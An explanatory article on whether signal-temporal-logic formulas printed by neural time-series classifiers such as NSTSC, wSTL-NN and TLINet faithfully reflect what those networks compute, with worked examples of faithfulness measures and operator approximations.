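# Whether symbolic explanations of a neural network's time-series decisions are faithful to the network

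## What is a symbolic explanation of a time-series decision, and when is it faithful?

A time-series classifier assigns a class to a sequence of measurements ordered in time. For example, it might classify a heartbeat recording as "normal" or "abnormal". Many such classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of fitted numbers that people cannot interpret directly. A symbolic explanation describes a model's decision as a logical formula or an if-then rule about values and times. The explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the decision depends on. An explanation can convince people, and even be true of the world, without being faithful to the model.

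Yan and Julius (2021), in *Neural Network for Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, trained a network to tell whether anyone was in an office. Their data were temperature, relative humidity, light, carbon dioxide and humidity ratio, recorded once a minute for just over two weeks in February 2015. They cut the log into sixteen-minute segments during which occupancy did not change, using 744 for training and 186 for testing. The network classified all but one of the test segments correctly. Logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method, got them all right. The network's attraction was instead the formula that Yan and Julius provided with it: a certain weighted sum of the five readings stays below a threshold at every minute from 0 to 15.

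More often, an explanation of a time-series decision is a highlighted stretch of the series. *L2GTX* (2026), a paper on summarising how a time-series network behaves, argues that a highlight leaves out the pattern inside the stretch, such as a rise or a peak. Rules can describe that pattern. For example, one rule in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) assigns a series to the positive class if it falls between time points 15 and 25 and then rises between 30 and 40. The rule has a precision of 0.83, meaning that 83 percent of the series that fit it are positive, and a recall of 0.89, meaning that 89 percent of the positive series fit it. Both figures compare the rule with the true classes rather than with a network's decisions.

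### Signal temporal logic

Much of the work on such formulas uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time. Engineers developed it to specify and monitor the behaviour of circuits, vehicles and other physical systems. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, define its formulas by a short grammar:

$$\varphi ::= \text{true} \mid x_i \ge 0 \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$$

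The statement $x_i \ge 0$ is a predicate, the smallest unit of a formula. Shifting the measurement allows other thresholds, such as "light ≥ 300". The signs $\neg$ and $\wedge$ stand for "not" and "and". The "until" formula $\varphi_1 \mathbf{U}_{[a,b]} \varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_1$ holds up to some moment between $a$ and $b$ at which $\varphi_2$ holds. The other operators are defined from these. "Or" ($\vee$) comes from "not" and "and". "Eventually" ($\Diamond_{[a,b]}\varphi$) is true if $\varphi$ holds at some moment in the interval, and "always" ($\Box_{[a,b]}\varphi$) is true if it holds at every moment in the interval.

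One temporal operator can contain another. *Guided by Stars* (Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a room that must reach 25 degrees within ten minutes and then stay above 22 for an hour, which is written $\Diamond_{[0,10]}(T \ge 25 \wedge \Box_{[0,60]}\,T \ge 22)$. The inner interval is counted from the moment the outer operator refers to, so the hour starts at a moment when the room is at least 25 degrees.

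Satisfaction in this sense is Boolean, a plain yes or no. STL also has a graded reading called robustness, written $\rho$, whose sign shows whether a series satisfies a formula and whose size shows by how much. For a predicate $x \ge c$ the robustness at time $t$ is the margin $x(t) - c$. The rest follows by recursion:

$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \quad \rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2) = \min(\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2)), \quad \rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2) = \max(\rho(\varphi_1), \rho(\varphi_2))$$

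"Always" takes the minimum of the robustness over its interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value $x$ | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Margin for $x \ge 3$ | −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Margin for $x \ge 4.5$ | −2.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

For the formula "always, from minute 1 to minute 4, $x \ge 3$", the margins are 2, 0.5, 3 and 1. The smallest is 0.5, so the series satisfies the formula with robustness 0.5. If the interval starts at minute 0 instead, the smallest margin is −1 and the series violates the formula. For "eventually, from minute 0 to minute 4, $x \ge 4.5$", the robustness is the largest margin, which is 1.5 at minute 3. Joining this formula by "and" to the satisfied "always" formula gives a robustness of min(0.5, 1.5) = 0.5. Joining it by "or" to the violated one gives max(−1, 1.5) = 1.5.

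Donzé and colleagues state two theorems about robustness. Positive robustness implies that the series satisfies the formula, and negative robustness implies that the series violates it. Robustness of 0 doesn't determine which is true. For example, a value of exactly 3 satisfies $x \ge 3$ and violates its negation, yet both formulas have robustness 0. Robustness is also a safety margin. If a series satisfies a formula with robustness 0.5, every series that differs from it by less than 0.5 at each moment also satisfies the formula.

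In the example, a single minute determines the "and" formula's robustness of 0.5, so raising minute 3 from 6 to 60 would not change it. Yan and Julius consider this a limitation because some minutes cannot matter more than others, so they attach a learned weight to each time point.

An STL formula is a classifier because the sign of its robustness can serve as a predicted label. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) scores formulas by multiplying the robustness by a true label of +1 or −1 and counting a positive product as a correct answer. If a network's outputs replace the true labels, the same calculation measures how well the formula matches the network.

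The two scores can differ because many formulas fit the same data. Yan, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-symbolic Models for Interpretable Time Series Classification using Temporal Logic Description*, plot a red series and a blue series, with a band marking values from 3 to 4. Only the red series is in the band at some point during time steps 3 to 4, and only the blue series is in it throughout steps 5 to 6. Either fact is enough to tell the two series apart. A network that separates them may be using one of these facts, both, or another difference, and we can't tell which from its correct answers.

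### Three routes to a formula

Researchers obtain formulas for a network in three main ways. Some build the network out of logical operators, so that its units compute "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" and its trained weights can be read as a formula. In *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022), such a network outputs the robustness of its formula, and the sign of that value gives the predicted class. Yan and Julius's office network, wSTL-NN, and Yan and colleagues' system, NSTSC, are built on the same principle. Others place a layer of ready-made formulas inside a network. STELLE, by Ferfoglia and colleagues, compares each series with a set of STL formulas, classifies it from the results, and reports the formulas that contributed most. A third group leaves a trained network as it is and fits rules to its behaviour. These rules either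 summarise the patterns the network responds to, as in *L2GTX*, or form a surrogate, a simpler model such as a decision tree that imitates the network.

A rule fitted from outside can be wrong about the network, and a formula taken from inside needs checking too. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models, argues that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. The paper, whose definitions are still in use, gives the example of attention weights, the numbers by which some networks distribute emphasis over their input. Researchers had treated these as built-in explanations until later work cast doubt on them.

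### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. They consider the worst case to be an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, such as one that persuades a judge to rely on a prediction of reoffending by giving reasons the model never used. They argue that people's opinions cannot test faithfulness, because anyone who knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation.

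An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the highlighted words and make better decisions, even though those words had nothing to do with the model's output.

Agreement with experts doesn't show that a formula is faithful to the network either. Yan and colleagues defend their formulas partly because they "match with domain knowledge". In data on healing wounds in mice, the formulas put the protein MMP-2 low at an early stage and high at a later one, in line with earlier biological findings. That is good evidence about wound healing in mice, but a formula about MMP-2 would match the biology just as well if the network relied on some other protein that rises at the same time.

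Accuracy on the true labels is the easiest of these to mistake for faithfulness, because it is a precise number. Suppose that occupied offices always have bright light and vacant ones never do, but a badly trained network ignores the light and outputs "occupied" whenever the room is warmer than 22 degrees, which is correct for 70 test segments out of 100. The rule "occupied if the light stays above 300 lux" classifies all 100 correctly, but it doesn't describe how the network decides. Its output matches the network's on the 70 segments the network gets right and differs on the 30 it gets wrong, which a person repairing the network would most want to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against using true labels anywhere in a test of faithfulness.

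*Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* reports accuracy for both the rules and the network, which is better than reporting only one, but two accuracies don't show how often the rules and the network agree. If each is right on 90 of 100 series, they may err on the same ten and agree on all 100, or err on different tens and agree on only 80.

### Agreement rate, sufficiency and necessity

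According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions and found that papers used the same name for different quantities and different names for the same quantity. Three quantities matter most for symbolic explanations.

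The agreement rate applies to any explanation that can itself produce an output, as a formula or a rule can. It is the share of inputs on which the explanation $E$ gives the same class as the network $f$:

$$A(E, f; \mathcal{X}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\{E(x) = f(x)\}$$

Many papers call this fidelity. The definition includes the set $\mathcal{X}$, which Subhash and colleagues describe only as inputs of interest, so the evaluator chooses which inputs to include.

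The evidence that an explanation cites, such as the values in a certain interval, is sufficient if holding it fixed preserves the decision however the rest of the input changes. It is necessary if removing or changing it changes the decision. The survey connects necessity with having no false positives (the explanation cites nothing irrelevant) and sufficiency with having no false negatives (it omits nothing that matters).

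An explanation can agree with the network on every recorded segment and still cite a feature that is neither necessary nor sufficient for the network's output. In the office example, a well-trained network might depend on carbon dioxide alone. Light and carbon dioxide rise and fall together in every recorded segment, because people switch on lamps and breathe, so the rule about light matches the network 100 percent of the time. But darkening the room without changing the carbon dioxide doesn't change the output, so the light was not necessary. It was not sufficient either, because the output flips when fresh air comes in while the light stays on.

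When a network's rule uses "eventually", a value can be sufficient for a decision without being necessary. Suppose a network outputs "alarm" if a series reaches 3 at any minute, and the explanation for the five-point series above cites the value 6 at minute 3. That value guarantees the alarm whatever happens at the other minutes, but it isn't necessary, because minutes 1, 2 and 4 also reach 3. The rule "alarm if minute 3 reaches 3" also generalizes poorly. Over a set of series that each have one peak, with the peaks spread evenly across the five minutes, it agrees with the network on one series in five.

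With "always", the reverse is true. Suppose a network outputs "steady" when every value from minute 1 to minute 4 is at least 3, and an explanation cites only minute 2. A value of at least 3 at minute 2 is necessary, because a drop below 3 there would change the output. It is not sufficient, because a drop below 3 at minute 4 would also change the output.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) proves the "eventually" result for networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. It grades sufficiency as $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that altering the uncited part changes the output, and necessity as $1 - e^{-q}$, where $q$ is the same probability for altering the cited part. In its example, a classifier outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one link. An explanation that cites one link out of several scores 1 for sufficiency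 and 0 for necessity. Its overall faithfulness, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0, although nothing in the explanation is untrue. To score above zero on necessity, it would have to cite every link, and the explanation of the alarm would have to cite all four minutes that reach 3. Even when every alteration of the cited part changes the output, necessity is only about 0.63.

They also show that a weaker version of sufficiency, which checks only whether the cited part alone produces the same output, reveals little. The classifiers "there is a link" and "every point has a link" are different, yet whenever they give the same output, the smallest parts that pass this check are identical. The same problem arises with time series. A series cut down to one minute with a value above 3 satisfies both "eventually above 3" and "always above 3", so that minute cannot show which of the two a network computes.

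### Degrees of faithfulness, and the inputs they refer to

"Removing" a measurement from a series means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can determine whether the evidence counts as necessary. In the "steady" example, replacing minute 2 with 0 changes the output, so the evidence counts as necessary, but replacing it with 4.1, the mean of the series, leaves the output the same. Subhash and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value, or baseline, significantly affects any such score.

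Two reasonable scores can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove for three common measures. Two of these are numerical versions of sufficiency and necessity. Write $s(x)$ for the network's score for its predicted class, $x^{R}$ for the input with only the cited part $R$ kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with $R$ removed:

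$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

A faithful explanation should have a low SUFF and a high COMP (for "comprehensiveness"), but the two measures can disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Suppose a network gives a score of 1 if the five-point series stays at 3 or more for two consecutive minutes, and 0 otherwise, and that removing a value means replacing it with 2. One explanation cites minutes 1 and 2. Keeping only those minutes preserves the score, so SUFF is 0. Removing them also preserves it, because minutes 3 and 4 remain, so COMP is 0 too. Another explanation cites minutes 1 and 3. Keeping only those minutes leaves no consecutive pair at 3 or more, and neither does removing them, so SUFF and COMP are both 1. The first explanation is therefore better on SUFF and the second is better on COMP.

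Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither measure is a flawed estimate of a single true quantity. They argue that the word "faithfulness" leaves open what the explanation claims about the model, which comparison inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Anyone measuring faithfulness has to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose, which sometimes settles only some of them.

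Jacovi and Goldberg give a separate reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They argue that an explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and must differ from the model on some inputs. If one such difference makes an explanation unfaithful, practically every explanation is unfaithful, and they call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or within a given region of inputs. The argument seems right for a ten-line rule set fitted to a large network. It is weaker for a network built from logical operators, because the full formula with all its weights could in principle lose nothing. In that case, information would be lost once someone shortened the formula to make it readable.

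The office rule shows why a degree of faithfulness means little until one names the inputs. On the recorded segments, "the light stays above 300 lux" agrees with the carbon dioxide network every time. On segments where light and carbon dioxide are each high half the time, independently of one another, it agrees half the time, no better than a coin toss. Someone can reasonably use the first figure to predict the network's output in the same office next week, but not to predict what will happen after the building installs automatic lighting.

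*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, and adds that any such check must be able to refute the explanation. Segments in which light and carbon dioxide always move together cannot refute the rule about light, but a recording of an empty, well-aired room with the lamps left on could.

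## Does a network built from logical operators compute the formula it prints?

The full formula of a network built from logical operators, including every trained number, is the network's calculation written in another notation. People usually read a shorter true-or-false version, such as "the value stays above 0.1955 from point 477 to point 481". This version can disagree with the network because the "and" and "always" neurons in NSTSC and wSTL-NN compute weighted averages instead of the minimum used in logic.

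The averages make training possible. Training adjusts a network's numbers in small steps, based on how small changes to those numbers affect the output. A minimum depends only on its smallest input, so the other inputs provide no information about which adjustments to make.

### The neurons of NSTSC

The simplest neurons in NSTSC compute predicates. For "$x \ge c$" with margin $r = x - c$, the neuron outputs a truth degree, a number from 0 to 1:

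$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-r}}$$

A margin of 0 gives 0.5, +1 gives 0.73 and −1 gives 0.27. "Not" turns $p$ into $1 - p$.

The "and" neuron starts from a learned offset $\beta$ and subtracts each part's shortfall from full truth, in proportion to that part's weight. "Always" is the same neuron with time points as its parts:

$$p(\Box\varphi) = h\Big(\beta - \sum_k \bar w_k\,(1 - p_k)\Big)$$

Here $p_k$ is the truth degree at point $k$, the weights $\bar w_k$ add up to 1, and $h$ cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. Yan and colleagues derive "or" from the rule that "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)". The same step gives "eventually":

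$$p(\Diamond\varphi) = h\Big(1 - \beta + \sum_k \bar w_k\,p_k\Big)$$

NSTSC applies such formulas to three views of a series: the raw values, the changes from one point to the next, and the strengths of its frequencies. In the frequency view, "always" refers to frequencies rather than moments. An "and" neuron combines the three results, and if its output is at least 0.5, the series counts as satisfying the formula.

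One formula separates only two groups, so NSTSC arranges several in a decision tree. At each node it trains a candidate for every class and every formula pattern on a fixed list, then keeps the one that splits the training data most cleanly. Series that satisfy the formula go left and the rest go right. The formula for a class combines the paths that lead to it, for example "(A and not B and not E) or (not A and C and F)", where each letter is the formula at one node.

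"And" has two meanings in the same printed formula. Between nodes it is ordinary logic, because each node passes on only a yes or no. Inside a node it is a weighted sum of truth degrees, so a strong part can make up for a false one.

### Where "always" and "eventually" coincide

Yan and colleagues start training with $\beta = 1$. Because the weights add up to 1, the "always" neuron simplifies to $h(\beta - 1 + m)$ and the "eventually" neuron to $h(1 - \beta + m)$, where $m = \sum_k \bar w_k p_k$ is the weighted mean of the truth degrees. At $\beta = 1$ both equal $m$, so "always" and "eventually" compute the same function. The "and" and "or" neurons likewise reduce to the same weighted mean.

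This identity follows from Yan and colleagues' equations, though they do not state it. It holds as long as the time window fits inside the series. When a window runs past the end, as it can in nested formulas, NSTSC leaves out the missing points, which is equivalent to counting them as fully true for "always" and fully false for "eventually".

The learned value of $\beta$ therefore decides how much the words mean. Combining the simplified expressions with the 0.5 cut-off gives the weighted mean that each neuron requires:

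| $\beta$ | "Always" holds if $m$ is at least | "Eventually" holds if $m$ is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When $\beta$ is below 1, "always" is stricter than "eventually", as it should be. Above 1 the order reverses, and an "always" neuron with $\beta = 1.4$ computes exactly what an "eventually" neuron computes with $\beta = 0.6$. The paper lists $\beta$ among the parameters to learn and sets no limit on it. It prints the weights and thresholds of its formulas but not their $\beta$ values, so a reader can't tell from a printed formula which row of the table applies.

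Training cannot find a $\beta$ that makes the neuron agree with the plain meaning of "always" when two or more points have positive weight. If every point lies exactly on the threshold, "always $x \ge c$" is true and $m$ is 0.5, so the neuron outputs "satisfied" only if $\beta$ is at least 1. If one point lies just below the threshold and the others far above it, "always" is false, but $m$ can come arbitrarily close to $1 - \bar w/2$, where $\bar w$ is the weight of the low point. For the neuron to reject every such series, $\beta$ must be at most $0.5 + \bar w/2$, which is less than 1.

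An intermediate value of $\beta$ can produce both kinds of error. With two equally weighted points and $\beta = 0.9$, margins of 0.1 and 0.1 give an output of about 0.42, which indicates a violation although both points are above the threshold. Margins of 3 and −0.1 give about 0.61, which indicates satisfaction although one point is below the threshold.

Yan and colleagues set three conditions for their neurons. A part of the formula with zero weight must have no effect, a heavier part must have at least as much effect as a lighter one, and raising a truth degree must not lower the output. None of these conditions requires the output to match whether the formula is true or false, and a plain weighted mean meets all three.

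### A crisp reading of the BeetleFly formula

BeetleFly is a benchmark with two classes, Beetle and Fly. Yan and colleagues describe the main parts of their Fly formula as requiring the distance to be larger than 0.1955 from point 477 to point 481 and the derivative to be larger than 0.0067 from point 228 to point 229. The distance condition comes from an "always" neuron that covers positions 0 to 531. Five of those positions have 96 percent of the weight.

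Consider a series that exceeds the threshold by 1 at point 479 and falls short of it by 1 everywhere else. With $\beta = 1$, the neuron computes the following:

| Point | Weight | Margin | Truth degree | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 477 | 0.005 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.001 |
| 478 | 0.080 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.022 |
| 479 | 0.824 | +1 | 0.731 | 0.602 |
| 480 | 0.041 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.011 |
| 481 | 0.010 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.003 |
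| All others | 0.040 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.011 |

The contributions add up to about 0.65, so the neuron outputs "satisfied". But the sentence "the distance is larger than 0.1955 from 477 to 481" is false at four of the five points.

At this $\beta$, the network in effect uses only point 479, so a sentence mentioning only that point would be more accurate than the paper's, which names an interval. If the value at point 479 exceeds the threshold by 0.44 or more, the output stays above 0.5 whatever the other 531 inputs are.

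The word "and" between distance and derivative has the same weakness. The neuron that joins the three views weights the raw values at 0.693, the derivative at 0.289 and the frequencies at 0.018. If the raw part has a truth degree of 0.73 and the other two have 0.27, then with $\beta = 1$ the result is about 0.59, which counts as satisfied although the derivative part is false.

With "or", the error is the opposite, and the neuron can indicate a violation when the formula is true. Yan and colleagues also print a formula for GunPoint, a benchmark of hand movements, that joins five conditions on the hand's position by "or". The formula is true even if only one condition holds. But with equal weights, $\beta = 1$, and margins of +1 for that condition and −1 for each of the others, the neuron outputs 0.36, which counts as a violation.

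These calculations show that the sentence and the neuron can give different answers, but not how often they do. In the BeetleFly data that Yan and colleagues plot, the Fly series lie above 0.1955 throughout points 477 to 481 and the Beetle series lie below it. The sentence and the neuron give the same answer on such data because neighbouring values rise and fall together. They differ on series with a narrow spike or dip, and a user who relies on the word "always" would expect the network to detect a dip.

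### The softmin average in wSTL-NN

wSTL-NN, the earlier network, works with margins directly and doesn't convert them into truth degrees. Its "always" neuron computes a weighted average in which low margins count for more:

$$r(\Box\varphi) = \frac{\sum_k \bar w_k\, e^{-r_k/\sigma}\, r_k}{\sum_k \bar w_k\, e^{-r_k/\sigma}}$$

Such an average is often called a softmin. The "eventually" neuron has $e^{+r_k/\sigma}$ in place of $e^{-r_k/\sigma}$, so high margins count for more, and the two neurons never compute quite the same function. The designer chooses $\sigma$, which controls how strongly each average favors low or high margins. Yan and Julius note that with equal weights and a small enough $\sigma$, the "and" neuron comes arbitrarily close to the true minimum. In their experiment they set $\sigma = 1$.

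How small $\sigma$ must be for the neuron to match the formula depends on the margins. For margins of −0.1, 2, 0.5, 3 and 1 with equal weights, the exact robustness of "always" is −0.1, a violation. The neuron outputs +0.43 when $\sigma = 1$, which counts as satisfaction, and −0.10 when $\sigma = 0.1$, which is almost exactly right.

The published office formula shows the effect with trained weights. The formula is satisfied, meaning "occupied", when its predicate holds at every minute from 0 to 15. The light reading has by far the largest influence on the predicate. If the readings enter in their original units, the other four together shift the sum by only about a hundredth in an ordinary office, so the predicate effectively tests whether the light reading is above roughly 131.

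Suppose the light reads 400 for fifteen minutes and 0 for one. The formula is false, with an exact robustness of about −0.99, but the network's output depends on which minute is dark. If it is minute 10, which has the largest weight (0.117), the output is −0.17, which correctly indicates a violation. If it is minute 12, which has the smallest weight (0.013), the output is +1.40, which wrongly indicates that the formula holds. The output is wrong in this way for twelve of the sixteen possible dark minutes.

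Brightening the other minutes can also change the output from "occupied" to "vacant". With minute 13 dark and the rest at 400, the output is about +0.75, or "occupied". With the rest at 800, it is −0.60, or "vacant", even though no reading has moved towards vacancy. As the margins at the bright minutes grow, they count less in the average, until the dark minute determines the result.

One could argue in defence of both networks that a weighted formula has a graded meaning, which the network computes exactly. This defence is fair for NSTSC's full formula, because Yan and colleagues define satisfaction as an output of at least 0.5, but the translation into plain words introduces errors. The defence is weaker for wSTL-NN, because Yan and Julius state that a weighted formula has the same true-or-false meaning as the formula without weights. By that definition, the segment with a dark minute 12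 violates the formula, yet the network outputs "occupied". Yan and Julius do not report how often this happened on their test segments.

### Networks designed to keep the sign right

There are other ways to make a minimum or maximum trainable besides weighted averages. In *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification*, Danyang Li and co-authors (2022) criticise the kind of average that wSTL-NN uses because it can turn a violation into a satisfaction. The same four people later extended their design in *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), where they call an approximation of the maximum "sound" if it is positive exactly when the true maximum is positive. This definition concerns only the sign of the approximation.

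Their main tool is the sparse softmax, which differs from an ordinary softmax average by a rescaling step. It works as follows:

1. Set the values outside the chosen time interval to zero.
2. Divide all values by the size of the largest one and multiply by a constant $h$, so that a positive maximum becomes exactly $h$.
3. Compute exponential weights from the rescaled values, with a sharpness $b$.
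4. Use these weights to average the original values inside the interval.

Li and colleagues prove that the result is sound for $n$ values if

$$h\,e^{bh} > \frac{n-1}{e\,b}$$

The proof bounds how much the other values can offset the positive maximum. After rescaling, the maximum contributes $h e^{bh}$ to the sum. Each other value contributes at least $-1/(eb)$, the minimum of the function $x e^{bx}$, however negative the value is. If the inequality holds, the other $n - 1$ values cannot cancel the maximum's contribution. With $h = b = 1$, the inequality holds for up to 8 values. For 60 values and the same sharpness $b$, $h = 2.3$ is enough.

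In the paper's example, a series has the values 2, 1.1, 0.9, 0 and −1 at steps 0 to 4, and the formula is "eventually, from step 1 to step 4, the value exceeds 1". The formula is true because the value at step 1 is 1.1, which gives a robustness of 0.1. An ordinary softmax average gives −0.246, which wrongly indicates that the formula is violated. The sparse softmax gives 0.076, which has the right sign but is not exact.

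"Always" uses the same function with the signs reversed, and the guarantee still holds except for series that lie exactly on the boundary. It also holds when operators are nested, because a maximum is positive exactly when at least one of its inputs is, so a layer whose inputs have the right signs produces outputs with the right signs. If every operator is sound, the network's answer and the crisp formula agree on all inputs away from the boundary, including series unlike any in the data, which measuring agreement on a test set could not establish.

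Besides the inequality, one of the guarantee's conditions is that each time point lies entirely inside or entirely outside an interval. TLINet can break this condition because the interval ends it learns needn't be whole numbers, and it marks the points between them with a function that rises from 0 to 1 over a short ramp. If the learned start is 4.3 and the ramp is one step wide, step 4 is 70 percent inside. A narrower ramp makes such partly included points rarer.

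TLINet also learns the probability that each subformula belongs to an "and" or an "or", and averages the result over all possible selections. Li and colleagues point out that this "averaged max" is sound only when every probability has reached 0 or 1. For example, if an "or" joins a subformula with robustness 0.5 and probability 0.7 to another with robustness −2 and probability 1, the true maximum is 0.5, but the averaged value is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−2) = −0.25, which has the wrong sign. Li and colleagues add a penalty $p(1-p)$ to the training objective, which pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1 but does not guarantee that they reach either value. The 2022 network avoids the problem by rounding its selection values to 0 or 1 whenever it computes an output.

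The experiments support soundness less directly than the proofs do. The 2022 paper compared its network with an otherwise identical one that used the ordinary softmax, on thirty pairings of simulated driving behaviours. Error rates varied across the pairings by about 10 percentage points for the sound network and about 50 for the softmax network, which did worst where timing mattered. Li and co-authors attribute the difference to soundness. But the error rates measure disagreement with the true labels, and the paper doesn't report how often the softmax network's output contradicted its own formula.

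A network with learned weights can still have a soundness guarantee. *Interpretable Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with Temporal Logic Neural Network* (2022) presents a weighted network with its own soundness theorem. Li and colleagues object that it trains slowly and that a separate, opaque network chooses the time intervals.

### Do newer systems keep the guarantee?

Several recent systems use a smooth maximum called log-sum-exp, $\frac{1}{b}\log\sum_i e^{b v_i}$, which doesn't preserve the sign of the exact maximum. *GradSTL* (2025), a tool for training with STL formulas, includes a machine-checked proof that its version approaches the exact maximum as the sharpness $b$ goes to infinity, but an error remains at any finite sharpness. With $b = 1$, an "or" of two statements that each fail by 0.1 comes out at +0.59. *ScanSTL* (2026) gives the largest possible excess for $n$ values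 as $\log(n)/b$, which is 0.41 for 60 values at a sharpness of 10. It keeps the smooth calculation separate from its exact evaluator, so a user can compare the two results.

*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on planning robot movements, uses "sound" in a weaker sense. It replaces each minimum and maximum with an approximation that never exceeds the exact value, so a positive result proves that the movement satisfies the formula, but a negative result proves nothing. That is enough for a planner, which must never accept a dangerous path, but a classifier must also be right when it reports that a formula is violated. The paper does bound the error in advance, so a classifier using this approximation could contradict its formula only on series that satisfy the formula by no more than that bound.

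Another approach discards the graded network after training. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) describes a monitor for STL properties that learns with smooth functions and then "hardens" into an exact circuit of three-valued logic gates (true, false and unknown). Only the circuit runs in use, so there is no longer a graded calculation whose result could differ from the circuit's.

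TLINet has become a common starting point for networks that learn formulas from data. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* and *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) both use it as their formula learner, and the latter keeps the penalties that push probabilities towards 0 or 1. The guarantee applies to such systems under the same conditions, so a trained network is worth checking against its formulas.

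Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*. Their network builds on TLINet and learns one formula per class. They evaluated every formula on every test series twice, once with the network's approximation and once exactly. The series were ship tracks, synthetic paths and robot-arm movements. The two results had the same sign in all 21,562 comparisons.

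Even so, the network and the exact formulas sometimes predicted different classes. The network classified 96.0 percent of the ship tracks correctly, and the exact formulas classified 98.0 percent correctly. The figures were 99.5 and 96.4 percent for the synthetic paths, and 89.5 and 87.1 percent for the robot arm. The difference comes from how the network chooses a class. Each class requires a series to satisfy that class's formula and violate all the others. The network adds up how far the series departs from each class's requirements and picks the class with the smallest total. This comparison depends on the sizes of the robustness values, but soundness guarantees only their signs.

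The network can therefore assign a series to a class whose formula the series violates. If a series violates every formula, the network picks the class whose formula the series violates least. For the robot arm's "rotate" task, the learned formula required a height slightly beyond anything in the recordings. No "rotate" test series satisfied the formula, but the network still classified 71 percent of those series correctly. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone cannot show whether series satisfy the formulas of their classes. The network always computed the sign of the "rotate" formula correctly, but that formula, read as the reason for a decision, was false every time the network correctly chose "rotate".

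## What is lost when low-weight parts of the formula are dropped?

NSTSC's main BeetleFly subformula has 1,596 weights on individual positions, one for each of 512 data points and 20 interval summaries in each of three views. That is too many to read, so Yan and colleagues put only the parts with the largest weights into words. Shortening is common in other methods too. For example, STELLE leaves out formulas of low relevance, and the rule lists that a program called NN2Rules extracts from trained networks also have shortened versions.

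Dropping low-weight parts of a formula can introduce errors separate from those caused by reading it as plain true-or-false logic. The size of these errors depends on the network's operators. In NSTSC, the total weight of the dropped parts limits how much the output can change, but a part with almost no weight can decide the output in wSTL-NN.

### A bound for NSTSC

When $\beta = 1$, the value at which training starts, each "and", "or", "always" and "eventually" neuron in NSTSC outputs a weighted mean $m$ of truth degrees. Suppose someone drops parts with a total weight of $\varepsilon$. Let $D$ be the weighted mean of the dropped parts and $K$ the weighted mean of the parts that remain. Then

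$$m = (1-\varepsilon)K + \varepsilon D$$

NSTSC divides its weights by their sum, so after the cut the neuron outputs $K$. The change in output is

$$K - m = \varepsilon\,(K - D)$$

Both $K$ and $D$ lie between 0 and 1, so dropping the low-weight parts changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$. The neuron's decision changes at 0.5, so every decision whose output is further than $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 stays the same.

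For example, a neuron whose three parts have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and truth degrees 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 outputs 0.49, a violation. Without the lightest part, it outputs 0.48/0.9, or about 0.53, which counts as satisfaction. The decision could change because 0.49 is within 0.1 of the cut-off. An output of 0.3 could not have crossed it.

A weighted mean of weighted means is also a weighted mean, so the effective weight of a condition in a nested formula is the product of the weights on the path from that condition to the output. For example, a condition with weight 0.1 inside a group with weight 0.8 has an effective weight of 0.08. Dropping several conditions changes the output by at most the sum of their effective weights. Applying "not" doesn't affect the size of any change.

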